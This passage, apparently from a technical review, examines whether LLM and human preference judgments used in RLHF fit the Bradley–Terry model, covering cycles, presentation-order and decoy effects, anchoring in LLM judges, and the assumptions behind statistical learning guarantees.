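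The excess remained when Chawla and colleagues analyzed each order and wording separately. Across the 27 model-task combinations for which they list results, the median excess was 3 percentage points. It ranged from 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas. Some violations were cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

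Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking can explain these choices, whatever the noise. This is too strong for three reasons:

- Strong stochastic transitivity can fail even when a single ranking predicts the likelier winner of every pair, for instance if judgments of some items vary more than judgments of others.
- The simulations treat differences in Borda score as a stand-in for differences in the underlying scores. By the researchers' own derivation, this works well only if the scores are close together.
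- The prompts label the two items with random letters, but the published procedure draws the letters once for each pair and reuses them in every repetition. If a model favours some letters, it will favour one item in that pair every time. Separating the data by order and wording doesn't remove this effect.

The second half of the paper offers better evidence of structure. Chawla and colleagues propose that a model has several rankings and uses one or another on each occasion. Their mixture model allows up to five sets of Bradley–Terry scores, each with its own share of coin flips. For DeepSeek-R1 14B, two of the fitted rankings put Denver third among the 50 cities by population, while the most heavily weighted one puts it 41st. (Denver is actually the 19th-largest US city.)

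To check that the extra scores weren't just fitting noise, they hid all the judgments of a fifth of the pairs, fitted the mixture to the rest and predicted the hidden win rates, then repeated this for each of the other fifths. The mixture usually predicted at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model, with the largest gains on half-lives and moral dilemmas and little or no gain on cities and jokes. A preference for certain letters can't explain the gains, because the letters on the hidden pairs were drawn separately.

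But the mixture doesn't explain all the inconsistency. In eight of the 28 combinations, it put essentially all its weight on one ranking, even though the choices had failed the single-ranking test. One of these was OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, where the excess shortfall was 7.7 points. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't distinguish several rankings from noise that is correlated across comparisons.

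### Moral principles

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea of several rankings more directly. The study gave five models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was morally worse. Each description violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty or fairness, so there were 21 pairs of principles. Each pair was tested at six levels of severity and in both orders, giving 12 sets of 21 choices for each model and 60 sets in all. The researchers read the probabilities from the first token of the answer, so there was almost no sampling noise.

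In 60% of the sets, the more probable choices formed a consistent ranking of the seven principles. Coin flips would produce a consistent ranking only 0.24% of the time, though Wasson and colleagues describe the result as partial and unstable structure. The models followed a ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair in only 13% of sets.

Only 22% of the sets could have come from a mixture of rankings. Regenwetter and colleagues applied the same requirement to choices between gambles, but it involves additional inequalities here because there are more than five options. Any mixture of Bradley–Terry models and coin flips meets this requirement, so the other 78% fit neither Bradley–Terry nor the kind of mixture that Chawla and colleagues propose.

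This is less damaging than it sounds, because the test allows no margin of error. Suppose a model prefers A to B and B to C with 95% probability, and A to C with 89%. The left side of the inequality is 0.95 + 0.95 − 0.89 = 1.01, which exceeds the limit of 1 by only 0.01, yet the whole set fails. Wasson and colleagues report how many sets failed but not by how much. They also turned off reasoning to read the first token, whereas Chawla and colleagues left it on for reasoning models. Wang and colleagues found that reasoning narrows the spread of a judge's probabilities, so the two methods might give different results even for the same model.

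Averaging made the models look much more consistent. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over its 12 sets, four of the five models had a consistent ranking and passed the mixture test. Gemini 2.5 Flash was one of them, although none of its 12 sets had passed the mixture test separately. A test on pooled labels can therefore be misleading, because pooling can hide inconsistent judgments, as it did here, or create a cycle from the judgments of consistent annotators.

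### Judgments in dollars

A consistent ranking isn't enough when a developer uses the size of the gaps between scores, as in the KL-penalized objective. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models to state such gaps in dollars. The models read a description of a person's preferences and judged flights, apartments or hotel rooms on that person's behalf. For some questions, they stated the most the person would pay for an item. For others, they were given two items with prices and stated how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

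If each item has a fixed value to the person, these answers must add up. If B is worth $40 more than A at the listed prices, and C is worth $30 more than B, then C must be worth $70 more than A. Bradley–Terry assumes the same additivity for scores, but no link function is involved here because the models' answers give the gaps directly.

Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and compared the averages, so that random variation between answers would largely cancel out. Depending on the model, between 6% and 69% of direct comparisons differed significantly from the sum of the steps. The mismatch was usually worse between the two kinds of question. The stated gap between two offers differed significantly from the gap implied by their separate valuations in 42% to 88% of cases, and in 2% to 13% the two methods clearly favoured opposite offers.

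The researchers also looked for the item values that best fit all the answers. For flights and apartments, the typical remaining error was 2% to 6% of the price, which might not matter much in practice. For hotels it was 19% to 45%, but the hotel questions were designed differently, with only three rooms at three prices.

These results don't directly refute Bradley–Terry, because a model could state inconsistent dollar amounts and still make choices that fit it. They do give a reason not to combine ratings and comparisons from an AI judge as if both measured the same reward. People are also inconsistent when they state what they would pay, and Ford and colleagues didn't ask people the same questions, so we can't tell whether the models are less consistent than people.

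### The case that cycles hardly matter

Brocai and Becker argue that inconsistency is mostly harmless because it is concentrated on pairs of similar quality. Under Bradley–Terry, reversing the verdict on two texts with a score gap of Δ changes the log-likelihood by exactly |Δ|. A reversal therefore has little effect on the fitted scores when the texts are nearly equal and a large effect when they are far apart.

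The most striking example is Gemma 3 4B. On the readability task, it gave the same verdict in both presentation orders for only 22% of pairs, and 27% of its triples were non-transitive, almost all because of ties. Yet its ranking had a correlation of 0.68 with the human ranking, about the same as the 0.69 for GPT-5.4 nano, which was consistent on 78% of pairs. Across the six judges and two tasks, a judge's consistency on pairs that were far apart in quality had a correlation of 0.90 with how well its ranking matched the human one.

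The correlation for intransitivity was −0.61, which Brocai and Becker consider too weak to be useful. It wasn't statistically significant, but with only 12 data points, that is only weak evidence that no relationship exists. A correlation of that size could well matter if it held up in a larger sample.

The argument also applies less well to RLHF than to the rankings Brocai and Becker studied. Their texts varied widely in quality, whereas a judge in RLHF often compares several responses from the same model. Many of those pairs will be close in quality, and a developer who wants the best response has to choose among the closest contenders. Brocai and Becker expect close pairs to become more important as judges improve.

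### Removing cycles from the data

If cycles are errors, removing them should improve the data. Hu and colleagues combine the preferences of several judges, then remove all cycles by deleting preferences with the smallest possible total weight. They prove that the probability of recovering the true order this way approaches 1 as the number of judges grows. The theorem assumes that a true order exists and that each judge independently reverses any given preference less than half the time. Since these assumptions already treat cycles as noise, the theorem can't show that they are. Independence is also doubtful if the judges share a bias, such as favoring long answers.

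The experiments are more informative because some of the tasks have right answers. Qwen2-72B wrote ten solutions to each programming problem and then judged which was best. Removing cycles from its preferences raised the share of problems solved from 61.0% to 68.9%. The average over five benchmarks rose less, from 53.1% to 55.0%. With three smaller judges combined, removing cycles raised the average from 54.9% to 56.1%. A correct program is better than an incorrect one, so it makes sense that many cycles on such problems are mistakes. This gives little reason to expect that many cycles in judgments of jokes or moral dilemmas are mistakes too.

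Yu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Max to compare responses from 14 models, ranked the responses in each inconsistent group by number of wins, and deleted the labels that disagreed with the ranking. This removed about 20% of the data. To test the effect of the filtering, they trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, as a judge on either the full or the filtered labels.

Filtering reduced the share of responses in inconsistent groups from 64.3% to 50.5%. Deleting a random 20% of the labels had almost no effect, so the improvement didn't come from having less data. But agreement with human judgments rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%, a difference that could easily be chance on a test with about 650 questions. The filter keeps labels that fit a ranking, so a judge trained on them would be expected to be more consistent. The tiny change in agreement with humans suggests that the deleted labels contained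 little information about what people prefer, whether or not they were errors. Yu and colleagues trained a judge rather than a policy, so the experiment doesn't show whether filtering would improve a model trained with RLHF.

### How to tell noise from structure

A cycle isn't due to sampling noise if each of its three win rates stays clearly above 50% as the number of calls grows. The researcher should show each pair in both orders equally often and draw new labels for every call, so that a preference for a position or a letter cancels out.

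A stable cycle could still be a quirk of one judge, like DeepSeek's confusion about Denver. It would be more convincing if other judges, and ideally people, showed a cycle in the same direction on the same three responses. Chawla and colleagues compare their fitted rankings across models and with human data, but they don't check whether individual cycles recur.

Predicting held-out pairs can help identify the kind of structure in the judgments. So far, the mixture of rankings has been compared only with Bradley–Terry models that give each item one score, with or without coin flips. A harder test would compare it with a model that gives each item one score and its own amount of noise. If the mixture still predicted better, that would be good evidence for several rankings.

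The most useful experiment for RLHF would train one group of policies on data without the labels that cause cycles, and another on data without an equal number of labels that don't cause cycles, taken from equally close pairs. Yu and colleagues' random deletion doesn't provide this control, because it removes easy and difficult pairs alike. If people preferred the first group's responses, the cycles were probably harmful noise. If they preferred the second group's, the labels that cause cycles contained real preferences that a single ranking can't express.

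## Experiments on presentation order, added options and anchors

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that A beats B depends only on the scores of A and B. Researchers can test this without knowing the scores by keeping both responses fixed and changing which one comes first, what other responses are on the screen, or whether the judge sees an earlier rating. If the choice probabilities change, they depend on more than the two scores. Adding a third response also tests independence of irrelevant alternatives, which the Plackett–Luce model assumes.

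### Swapping the order

Multiplying the first response's strength by a constant, as in Bradley's extension of the model, is the same as adding a bonus b to its score:

P(A beats B when A is first) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + b)

P(A beats B when A is second) = σ(r(A) − r(B) − b)

A negative b favours the second response. Researchers usually look for an order effect by asking a judge to compare the same two responses in both orders and measuring how often the verdict changes. But some of those changes may be random. Randomness alone can produce a rate of up to 50% if the judge has to name a winner, or up to two-thirds if it can also declare a tie.

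Feng and colleagues ran this test on 1,120 pairs of answers and allowed ties. The verdict changed on 25.3% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. Only Llama's figure is too high for randomness alone to explain. Randomness probably isn't the main cause for the other two models either, because the results were similar when the researchers changed the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are.

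An order effect should matter most when two responses are close in quality. If a judge always picks the response with the higher total of score and position bonus, swapping the order changes its verdict exactly when the score gap is smaller than the bonus. Results on Feng and colleagues' main benchmark fit this pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent of 13 judges, changed its verdict on 7.2% of pairs when the answers came from six different models and on 25.0% when one model wrote them all. For GPT-5-Chat, the rates were 14.3% and 43.6%. The higher rates are more relevant to RLHF when both responses in a comparison come from the same policy.

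Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, used almost identical responses. They took 258 chatbot answers and inserted an advertisement at one of four points, adjusting its wording slightly to fit. Eight judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then compared every pair of versions in both orders on six criteria, such as how naturally the text read. The judges changed their verdicts between the two orders 31.4% of the time on average, and the most consistent judge, Grok 4.1, did so 24.4% of the time.

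Ai and colleagues also estimated the bonus by fitting a Bradley–Terry model with one extra parameter for order and another for ties. When asked for their overall preference, six of the eight judges favoured the second version, whether or not the advertisement carried a "sponsored" label, and Llama 4 Maverick favoured the first. GPT-5.4 had no detectable bonus, but its verdict changed on 13% of pairs with labelled advertisements and 23% with unlabelled ones. These changes must come from randomness, or from order effects that favour the first version in some pairs and the second in others.

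Some judges have a much larger bonus. In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) had three models compare text summaries in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order in 908 comparisons. It chose whichever summary came second both times in 794 of these, and whichever came first both times in one. DeepSeek V4 Flash's verdict depended on the order in 142 comparisons. It chose the second summary both times in 68 of these and the first both times in 38.

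People seem to be less affected. In Ai and colleagues' experiment, human annotators chose the version on the left in about 51% of the judgments that weren't ties. Sides were assigned at random, so a shared preference for one side would have moved this figure away from 50%. But only one person judged each pair, in one order, so the data don't show how often swapping the sides would change a person's choice.

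*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) compared responses from 30 models in ten Indian languages. Three people and GPT-4 judged each pair, and about 2,000 pairs appeared a second time in the opposite order. Both the people and GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders more than 90% of the time on average.

This is much better than the rates in the other experiments, but the comparisons were probably easier. The models ranged from GPT-4o to small models that sometimes wrote gibberish in these languages, so many pairs would not have been close. The study also used the three people's majority vote as the human verdict, which hides individual inconsistency. If each person picks the better response 90% of the time, one person will repeat their choice 82% of the time and a majority of three 95%. On the easier version of Feng and colleagues' test, where a different person judged each order,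 the two human verdicts differed for 14.5% of pairs, less than half the rate on the harder version.

### What balancing the order achieves

The usual remedy is to randomize the order, so that each response comes first about half the time. Suppose A's score is 1 higher than B's, and whichever response comes first gets a bonus of 1.

| Position of A | Gap including the bonus | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|
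| First | 2 | 88.1% |
| Second | 0 | 50.0% |
| Each half the time | – | 69.0% |

Without the bonus, A would win 73.1% of the time. A win rate of 69.0% corresponds to a gap of 0.80, so a Bradley–Terry fit that ignores presentation order correctly ranks A above B but underestimates the gap.

Balancing always preserves the ranking of two responses under this model. If the true gap is d, A wins more than half of its comparisons exactly when σ(d + b) > 1 − σ(d − b). The right side equals σ(b − d), so the condition is d + b > b − d, which is true whenever d is positive. Without balancing, the ranking can be wrong. If b = 1 and A is better by 0.5 but always comes second, B wins 62% of the time.

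The gaps don't all shrink by the same proportion. With a bonus of 1, a true gap of 1 becomes 0.80 and a true gap of 2 becomes 1.67. So if A is 1 ahead of B and B is 1 ahead of C, the fitted gaps between neighbours add up to 1.60, but the fitted gap between A and C is 1.67. The balanced data therefore fail the product test slightly, even though each judgment follows Bradley–Terry with a constant bonus. The misfit grows with the bonus. With a bonus of 3, A beats B and B beats C 55% of the time. Bradley–Terry would then predict that A beats C 60% of the time, but the actual rate is 63%. Xu and colleagues averaged their judges' probabilities over both orders, which may account for a small part of the misfit they measured.

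Applying the same calculation to the estimated bonuses shows how much the loss depends on the judge. The figures below ignore ties. For the summaries, the bonus is twice the coefficient that Zhang and colleagues report, because their model adds it to one response and subtracts it from the other.

| Judge and task | Size of the bonus for the second response | Fitted gap when the true gap is 1 |
|---|---|---|
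| GPT-5.4, labelled advertisements | 0.04 (not significant) | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, summaries | 0.22 (not significant) | 0.99 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, labelled advertisements | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o mini, summaries | 1.14 | 0.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, summaries | 4.70 | 0.04 |

Balancing works fairly well for most of these judges. With a bonus as large as Claude Haiku's, it preserves the ranking only in principle, because the better response wins just 51% of the time. Putting that rate two standard errors above 50% would take about 9,000 judgments, compared with fewer than 20 if there were no bonus. The estimate of 4.70 is uncertain, though, because the judges answered at temperature zero, so each answer shows which summary a judge favoured but not how strongly. The estimate therefore depends partly on how much Zhang and colleagues assumed summaries differ in quality.

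A developer who can read a judge's probabilities can avoid the shrinkage by averaging log-odds instead of win rates. In the example, A's log-odds are 2 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second. Their average, 1, is the true gap, and half their difference, also 1, is the bonus. Zhang and colleagues prove that this works whenever the bonus is constant, and that the bonus and the gap can't be separated using only one order. Human annotators give only a verdict, but a developer can record which response came first and fit the bonus as an extra parameter of the reward model.

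Both corrections assume that the bonus is the same for every pair, which may not be true. GPT-5.4 had no detectable bonus for overall preference, but had one in 7 of the 12 combinations of criterion and labelling that Ai and colleagues tested. Its bonus seems to depend on the question, so it may depend on the responses too.

Removing the order effect also does not make a judge's preferences match people's. After this correction, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the version with a labelled advertisement at the end 85% of the four versions' total Bradley–Terry strength, while the human annotators gave it 36%.

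### Adding an inferior option

Adding a worse option can make a better one more popular. Huber, Payne and Puto documented this in consumer choices in 1982, and researchers now call it the attraction effect. The added option, or decoy, is worse than one existing option (the target) in every respect but worse than the other (the competitor) in only some, which makes it "asymmetrically dominated". Suppose response A is accurate but hard to read, while B is easy to read but less accurate. A decoy for A would be slightly less accurate than A and even harder to read, but still more accurate than B.

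The attraction effect violates independence of irrelevant alternatives in the opposite direction from the red bus–blue bus problem, because adding a decoy for A increases A's share of choices instead of reducing it.

A different noise distribution or disagreement among annotators can't explain the attraction effect either. If each person picks whichever option has the highest score for them at that moment, anyone who picks A from three options would also have picked it with only A and B available. Adding the third option therefore can't increase A's share. This holds even when people with different rankings are pooled, although pooling them can create a cycle.

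Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, tested two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as recruiters. The prompt named a job and two equally important qualifications. In the nursing example, one candidate had three years' experience of clinical decision-making and six of patient care, and the other had six and three. A third candidate, the decoy, had two years of clinical decision-making and five of patient care. This candidate was worse than the first on both qualifications but had more experience of patient care than the second. The researchers used all six orders of the candidates because both models strongly favoured candidates in particular positions or with particular letters.

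The decoy made GPT-3.5 more likely to choose the target for all six jobs, and GPT-4 for all but mechanical engineer, where the effect appeared once the decoy had the same degree as the target. Decoys that were worse than the competitor helped the competitor instead, and candidates worse than both had little influence, so adding a third candidate probably doesn't just make the models more erratic. Warning the models about decoys didn't remove the effect. With GPT-3.5, the effect was stronger when the decoy and the target had the same gender, even though gender had nothing to do with their qualifications.

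In Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, 12 models chose between investment portfolios described by their expected return and risk. The researchers then added a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than both of the others. This portfolio is not a decoy in the usual sense, since it gives neither original portfolio an advantage. If D is the resulting change in the log-odds between the original two, their index is

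2 / (1 + e^|D|)

A score of 1 means the odds did not change, and a score of 0.5 means they changed by a factor of three. The models' average scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B (a factor of roughly 15) to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B (a factor of about 1.2).

The index partly measures how decisive a model is. In Buchanan and Foster's fitted models, an extra percentage point of expected return changes Gemma's log-odds by about 1.5 and Llama's by only about 0.04. The third portfolio therefore affected Gemma roughly as much as a 2-point change in return, and Llama roughly as much as a 4-point change. The effect was larger for Llama when measured in return, but a reward fitted to the choices would be distorted much more for Gemma, because Bradley–Terry scores are measured in log-odds.

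Eleven of the 12 models scored lower on reflexivity than on independence of irrelevant alternatives, which Buchanan and Foster call the weakest of the six axioms they tested. The reflexivity test offers a model two identical portfolios, so any preference must come from their positions or labels. Seven models scored below 0.02, which means they put more than 99% of their probability on one of the two labels.

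Buchanan and Foster consider this harmless because either choice leads to the same portfolio. But a preference for a position could also decide a close choice between different portfolios. The models got nearly perfect scores on most of the other tests, but only after the researchers averaged the log-odds over both orders to remove the position effect. Those scores therefore don't show that position is harmless when a model is given the options in only one order.

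Decoys are a problem mainly when annotators see several responses together, for instance when they rank four to nine at once. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs, and the other seven responses may have influenced the judgment of each pair. If the developer stores only the pairs, the reward model cannot correct for this. Showing two responses at a time removes the decoy from the screen, but an annotator who judges several pairs for the same prompt in a row may remember earlier responses. Feng and colleagues separated such pairs in their human experiment to reduce this influence.

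It's hard to say how much decoys affect human rankings of chatbot responses, because these two experiments tested only models. Valkanova and Yordanov cite many demonstrations of the attraction effect in people, along with some failed replications from 2014. The effect might be weaker for long responses, where it takes some work to notice that one is worse than another in every way. But they also cite an experiment in which the effect persisted when people judged job candidates from videos, without any numbers.

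### Showing an earlier score

Anchoring is the tendency for a number that people have just seen to influence their estimates. In the classic demonstration by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people spun a wheel of fortune and then estimated what percentage of countries in the United Nations were African. They guessed 25% when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45% when it stopped at 65.

AI judges may see earlier scores when developers repeatedly revise and re-evaluate a response. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models rate 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition the judge saw only the task, the text and the rubric. In another it was also told that the text was a revision, along with its attempt number and previous score. These scores were random numbers below 4, but the judge didn't know that.

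The added information lowered the average rating for seven of the eight judges. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, which reduced their shares of passing ratings by 22 and 14 percentage points, respectively. Llama 3.3 70B's average fell by less than 0.03 points, and Llama 3.1 8B's showed no clear change. The effect was much smaller for code reviews than for summaries, creative writing or factual answers.

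This may not be anchoring in Tversky and Kahneman's sense. When Kapetanovic and colleagues examined the token probabilities of selected judges, the presence of an earlier score mattered much more than its value. They also never showed an earlier score above the pass mark, so we can't tell from the experiment whether ratings moved towards the earlier score or fell in general. A judge might reasonably infer from a failing score that an earlier evaluator had found a fault, but whatever the cause, the second rating depends on the first.

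These were ratings of single responses rather than choices between two, so they don't test Bradley–Terry directly. If an earlier score lowers both responses' ratings by the same amount, the gap between them doesn't change. If only one response has an earlier score, the gap can change, and so can the result when the developer turns the ratings into a comparison. Suppose A would get 3.9 and B would get 4.1, but the judge also sees a failing score for an earlier version of B. A drop of 0.41 would bring B down to about 3.7, and A would win.

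Random ordering doesn't help here, because the earlier score stays attached to its response. If the first judge made a mistake, the second may repeat it. Kapetanovic and colleagues found evidence of this in an industry classification task with correct labels set by people. Showing a judge a wrong earlier label blocked 48% of the corrections it would otherwise have made, and changed 10% of its correct answers to the wrong label.

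Hiding earlier scores seems safer than telling the judge to ignore them. In a test on one judge and one task, neither a warning nor a request for step-by-step reasoning reduced the drop in ratings, although a warning improved accuracy in the classification task. Hiding scores may not be better for human annotators. Kapetanovic and colleagues cite research in which seeing earlier scores helped people calibrate their own when individual ratings were noisy.

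## How a learning guarantee uses the Bradley–Terry assumption

Cycles, order effects and decoys all break the rule that a win rate depends only on two scores. What this does to a learning guarantee depends on where the proof uses the rule. The standard proof comes from Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They assume that the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right and that the true reward is linear:

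r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y)

Here φ(x, y) is a list of d known numbers, called features, that describe response y to prompt x, and θ is the list of their weights. In a language model, the features could be the activations that feed the final layer. Fitting the reward model is then logistic regression on the difference between two responses' features.

### The bound

The policy's loss is the average true reward of the best response to each prompt, minus the average true reward of the policy's responses. This version has no KL penalty. With probability at least 1 − δ,

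loss ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² ) · ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) (φ* − v)‖

- n is the number of comparisons, and C is a fixed constant.
- B is the largest allowed length of θ. If L is the largest length of a feature vector, no two rewards can differ by more than M = 2LB.
- γ = 1/(2 + e^M + e^(−M)) is the slope of the logistic curve at a reward gap of M, where it is flattest.
- Σ is the average of zzᵀ over the comparisons, where z is the difference between the two responses' features.
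- φ* is the average feature vector of the best responses, and v is any fixed vector to measure it from.
- λ is a small positive number that makes the matrix invertible, and I is the identity matrix.

The bound applies to a pessimistic policy, which maximizes its average reward under the least favourable θ that the data leave plausible.

If the comparisons vary in every direction that matters, λ can be zero, and the bound becomes C times the product of √((d + log(1/δ))/n), 1/γ and the final term, which measures coverage. Each of these three factors comes from a different step of the proof.

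### From labels to win probabilities

For each comparison, let e be the label (1 if the first response won, 0 if it lost) minus the true probability of a win. Let Δ be the fitted reward gap minus the true gap. The inequality that starts the proof is equivalent to

average KL(true ‖ fitted) ≤ average of e × Δ

The left side is the KL divergence between the true and fitted win probabilities, averaged over the compared pairs. The inequality holds because maximum likelihood picks the candidate reward that makes the labels most probable. If the true reward is among the candidates (realizability), the labels are at least as probable under the fitted reward as under the true one.

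Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, e has mean zero for every pair. If the labels are also independent, the values of e mostly cancel, and the right side is at most about √((d + log(1/δ))/n) times the root-mean-square size of Δ.

The cancellation fails when preferences violate Bradley–Terry. Suppose A beats B and B beats C 70% of the time, but A beats C only 60% of the time. A reward that fits the first two pairs predicts 84.5% for A against C, so e averages −0.245 on that pair however many labels the developer collects. Fitting all three pairs spreads the error across them but can't remove it. The fit still converges as data accumulate, but only to the reward whose predictions are closest to the true probabilities in KL divergence, and those predictions may still be inaccurate.

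Zhu and colleagues also prove bounds for when annotators rank several responses, one for fitting the whole ranking and one for the common shortcut of splitting it into pairs. Both proofs need the Plackett–Luce assumption to show that e averages zero, so neither works if the ranking includes a decoy.

### From win probabilities to reward gaps

Finding a policy that maximizes reward requires accurate rewards, so the proof has to convert an error in win rates into an error in reward gaps. The size of the resulting error depends on the slope of the logistic curve. A small error in the win rate means a small error in the gap where the curve is steep, but it can mean a much larger one where the curve is nearly flat. For example, gaps of 9 and 10 correspond to win rates of 99.988% and 99.995%.

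The proof uses γ, the smallest slope in the allowed range, so the KL divergence for a pair is at least (γ/2)Δ². Combined with the previous step, this means the typical size of Δ is at most a constant times (1/γ) · √((d + log(1/δ))/n). The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy therefore grows with 1/γ².

| Largest allowed reward gap (M) | Win rate at that gap | 1/γ | Comparisons needed, relative to M = 1 |
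|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 5.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 870 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 19 million |

(The published lemma defines γ with LB in place of 2LB, but its proof uses 2LB, which is the actual limit on reward gaps.)

These constants make the guarantee very weak for a real reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives 4,096 as the number of features in LLaMA 7B, a small language model. With that many features, if we set the unspecified constant to 1 and ignore δ, guaranteeing a typical gap error of 0.5 requires about 420,000 comparisons when M is 1 and about 370 million when M is 5.

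A real fit may do much better than this guarantee. With enough data, its accuracy depends on the slope at the gaps that occur in the dataset, and many of those gaps may be small. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method can achieve an error of smaller order than √(d/n) times the coverage term. That lower bound doesn't contain 1/γ, so it doesn't settle whether such a large constant is unavoidable.

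Inferring reward gaps from win rates requires win rates to change with the size of the gap. If annotators always pick the better response, however slight the difference, every win rate is 0% or 100%, and the labels show only the order of the responses, not the size of the gaps. A policy trained with a KL penalty depends on those gaps, so some randomness in annotators' choices helps.

### From reward gaps to the policy

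So far the proof bounds the error only on pairs like those in the dataset. The coverage term extends this bound to the responses that matter for the policy. Suppose only 1% of the compared pairs differ in some feature, by one unit each, and this feature varies independently of the others. If the best response differs from the reference point v by one unit of that feature, the coverage term is 1/√0.01 = 10, so the error there can be ten times the typical error in the data. If no pair differs in that feature, the comparisons contain no information about its weight and the bound is useless.

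This step again relies on realizability. Each feature must have the same weight for all responses, because otherwise a small error on the compared pairs would imply nothing about the error on other pairs.

A policy that simply maximises the fitted reward can do badly if the data cover only the best response. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible responses in which n − 1 of the n comparisons involve the same two responses and only one involves a third. The worse response wins that one comparison with a probability of about 27%, and the fitted reward may then be highest for a response that is at least 1 unit worse than the best one. The policy's expected loss is at least 0.1 for every n above 1, because the extra comparisons all involve the same pair.

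### Beyond linear rewards

Real reward models are neural networks whose features change during training. When Zhu and colleagues extend their own proof to nonlinear rewards, they get an extra term that doesn't shrink with n. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by tracking errors in the rewards themselves instead of errors in θ. For any reward class that contains the true reward, they prove that

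loss ≤ √( c · K² · κ² · log(N/δ) / n )

Here c is a constant and N measures the size of the reward class. For a linear class, log N is roughly d. The constant κ equals 1/γ for the logistic curve, so it is again about 150 if rewards lie between 0 and 5, and about 22,000 if they lie between 0 and 10. K measures coverage. Each reward in the class has an error in the reward gap between the target policy's responses and a reference set, and a typical error on the compared pairs. K is the largest ratio of the first error to the second over all rewards in the class.

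The same three-step proof works for any increasing link function whose slope is positive throughout the range, provided the learner knows which function it is. It therefore covers preferences that follow Thurstone's normal curve, but it doesn't apply when the developer fits a different curve from the one the preferences follow.

Zhan and colleagues also show that the dataset must cover whole responses, not just their parts. For example, if responses have two words, each either "a" or "b", a dataset that compares only "ab" with "ba" includes both words in both positions. But whether the true reward is the number of a's or the number of b's, "ab" and "ba" have equal rewards, so each is preferred with probability one half. No amount of this data can show whether "aa" or "bb" is best.

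### Learning online, with or without a reward

In online RLHF, people compare new responses that the policy generates during training. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyses this setting under both the Bradley–Terry model and a general preference model, which allows any win rate for each pair. In each round, people compare a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy, then the learner refits its model and updates the policy.

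Without a reward, training needs a different objective. Wu and colleagues treat training as a game between two policies, each scored by how often it wins comparisons against the other, minus a KL penalty. The target is the game's equilibrium, a policy that no other policy can beat once the penalties are included. This objective makes sense even if preferences are cyclic.

For the general model, the total loss over T rounds is at most on the order of

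e^(1/β) · D · log(N_P · T/δ)

where β is the strength of the KL penalty, N_P is the number of candidate preference functions, and D measures how many times new comparisons can differ substantially from earlier ones. If D stays bounded, the total grows only with the logarithm of T, so the average loss per round falls almost as fast as 1/T. The result for Bradley–Terry has the same order in T. The earlier bounds fall more slowly, as 1/√n, but they measure loss in plain reward, while these include the KL penalty.

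The penalty also keeps the probability of each response under the ideal policy within a factor of e^(1/β) of its probability under the reference policy, so responses sampled from the reference policy already cover the ideal one. However, the bound then includes the factor e^(1/β), which is about 2.7 when β is 1 but about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

The general model doesn't require a reward, but it still requires realizability, meaning that the true preference function must belong to the learner's set of candidates. This assumption is weaker than the Bradley–Terry one only if the set includes functions that no reward can produce. The Bradley–Terry version requires a true reward, which Wu and colleagues assume lies between 0 and 1. With the standard logistic curve, this bound means that no response can beat another more than 73% of the time.

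### A true reward outside the class

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, drop realizability. They still assume that preferences follow Bradley–Terry for some true reward r*, with values between 0 and 1, but r* no longer has to be linear. Instead, some linear reward must be within ε of r* for every prompt and response. This ε is the approximation error. Their bound for RLHF, leaving out constants and logarithms in the middle term, is

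loss ≤ P + Λ_R √(d_R/n) + 2ε

P is the part of the loss that comes from using a KL penalty when the aim is plain reward. It is at most β times the KL divergence of the best policy from the reference policy. Λ_R measures coverage, and d_R is the number of reward features. The 2ε term is there because the loss compares the average rewards of two policies, and replacing r* with the linear reward can shift each average by up to ε. If ε is 0.05, this term is 0.1, even with unlimited data.

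The factor of 2 seems too small. The labels come from r*, and the fitted reward converges to whichever linear reward best predicts the comparisons in the dataset. The proof instead assumes that it converges to the linear reward nearest to r*, as it would if that linear reward had generated the labels.

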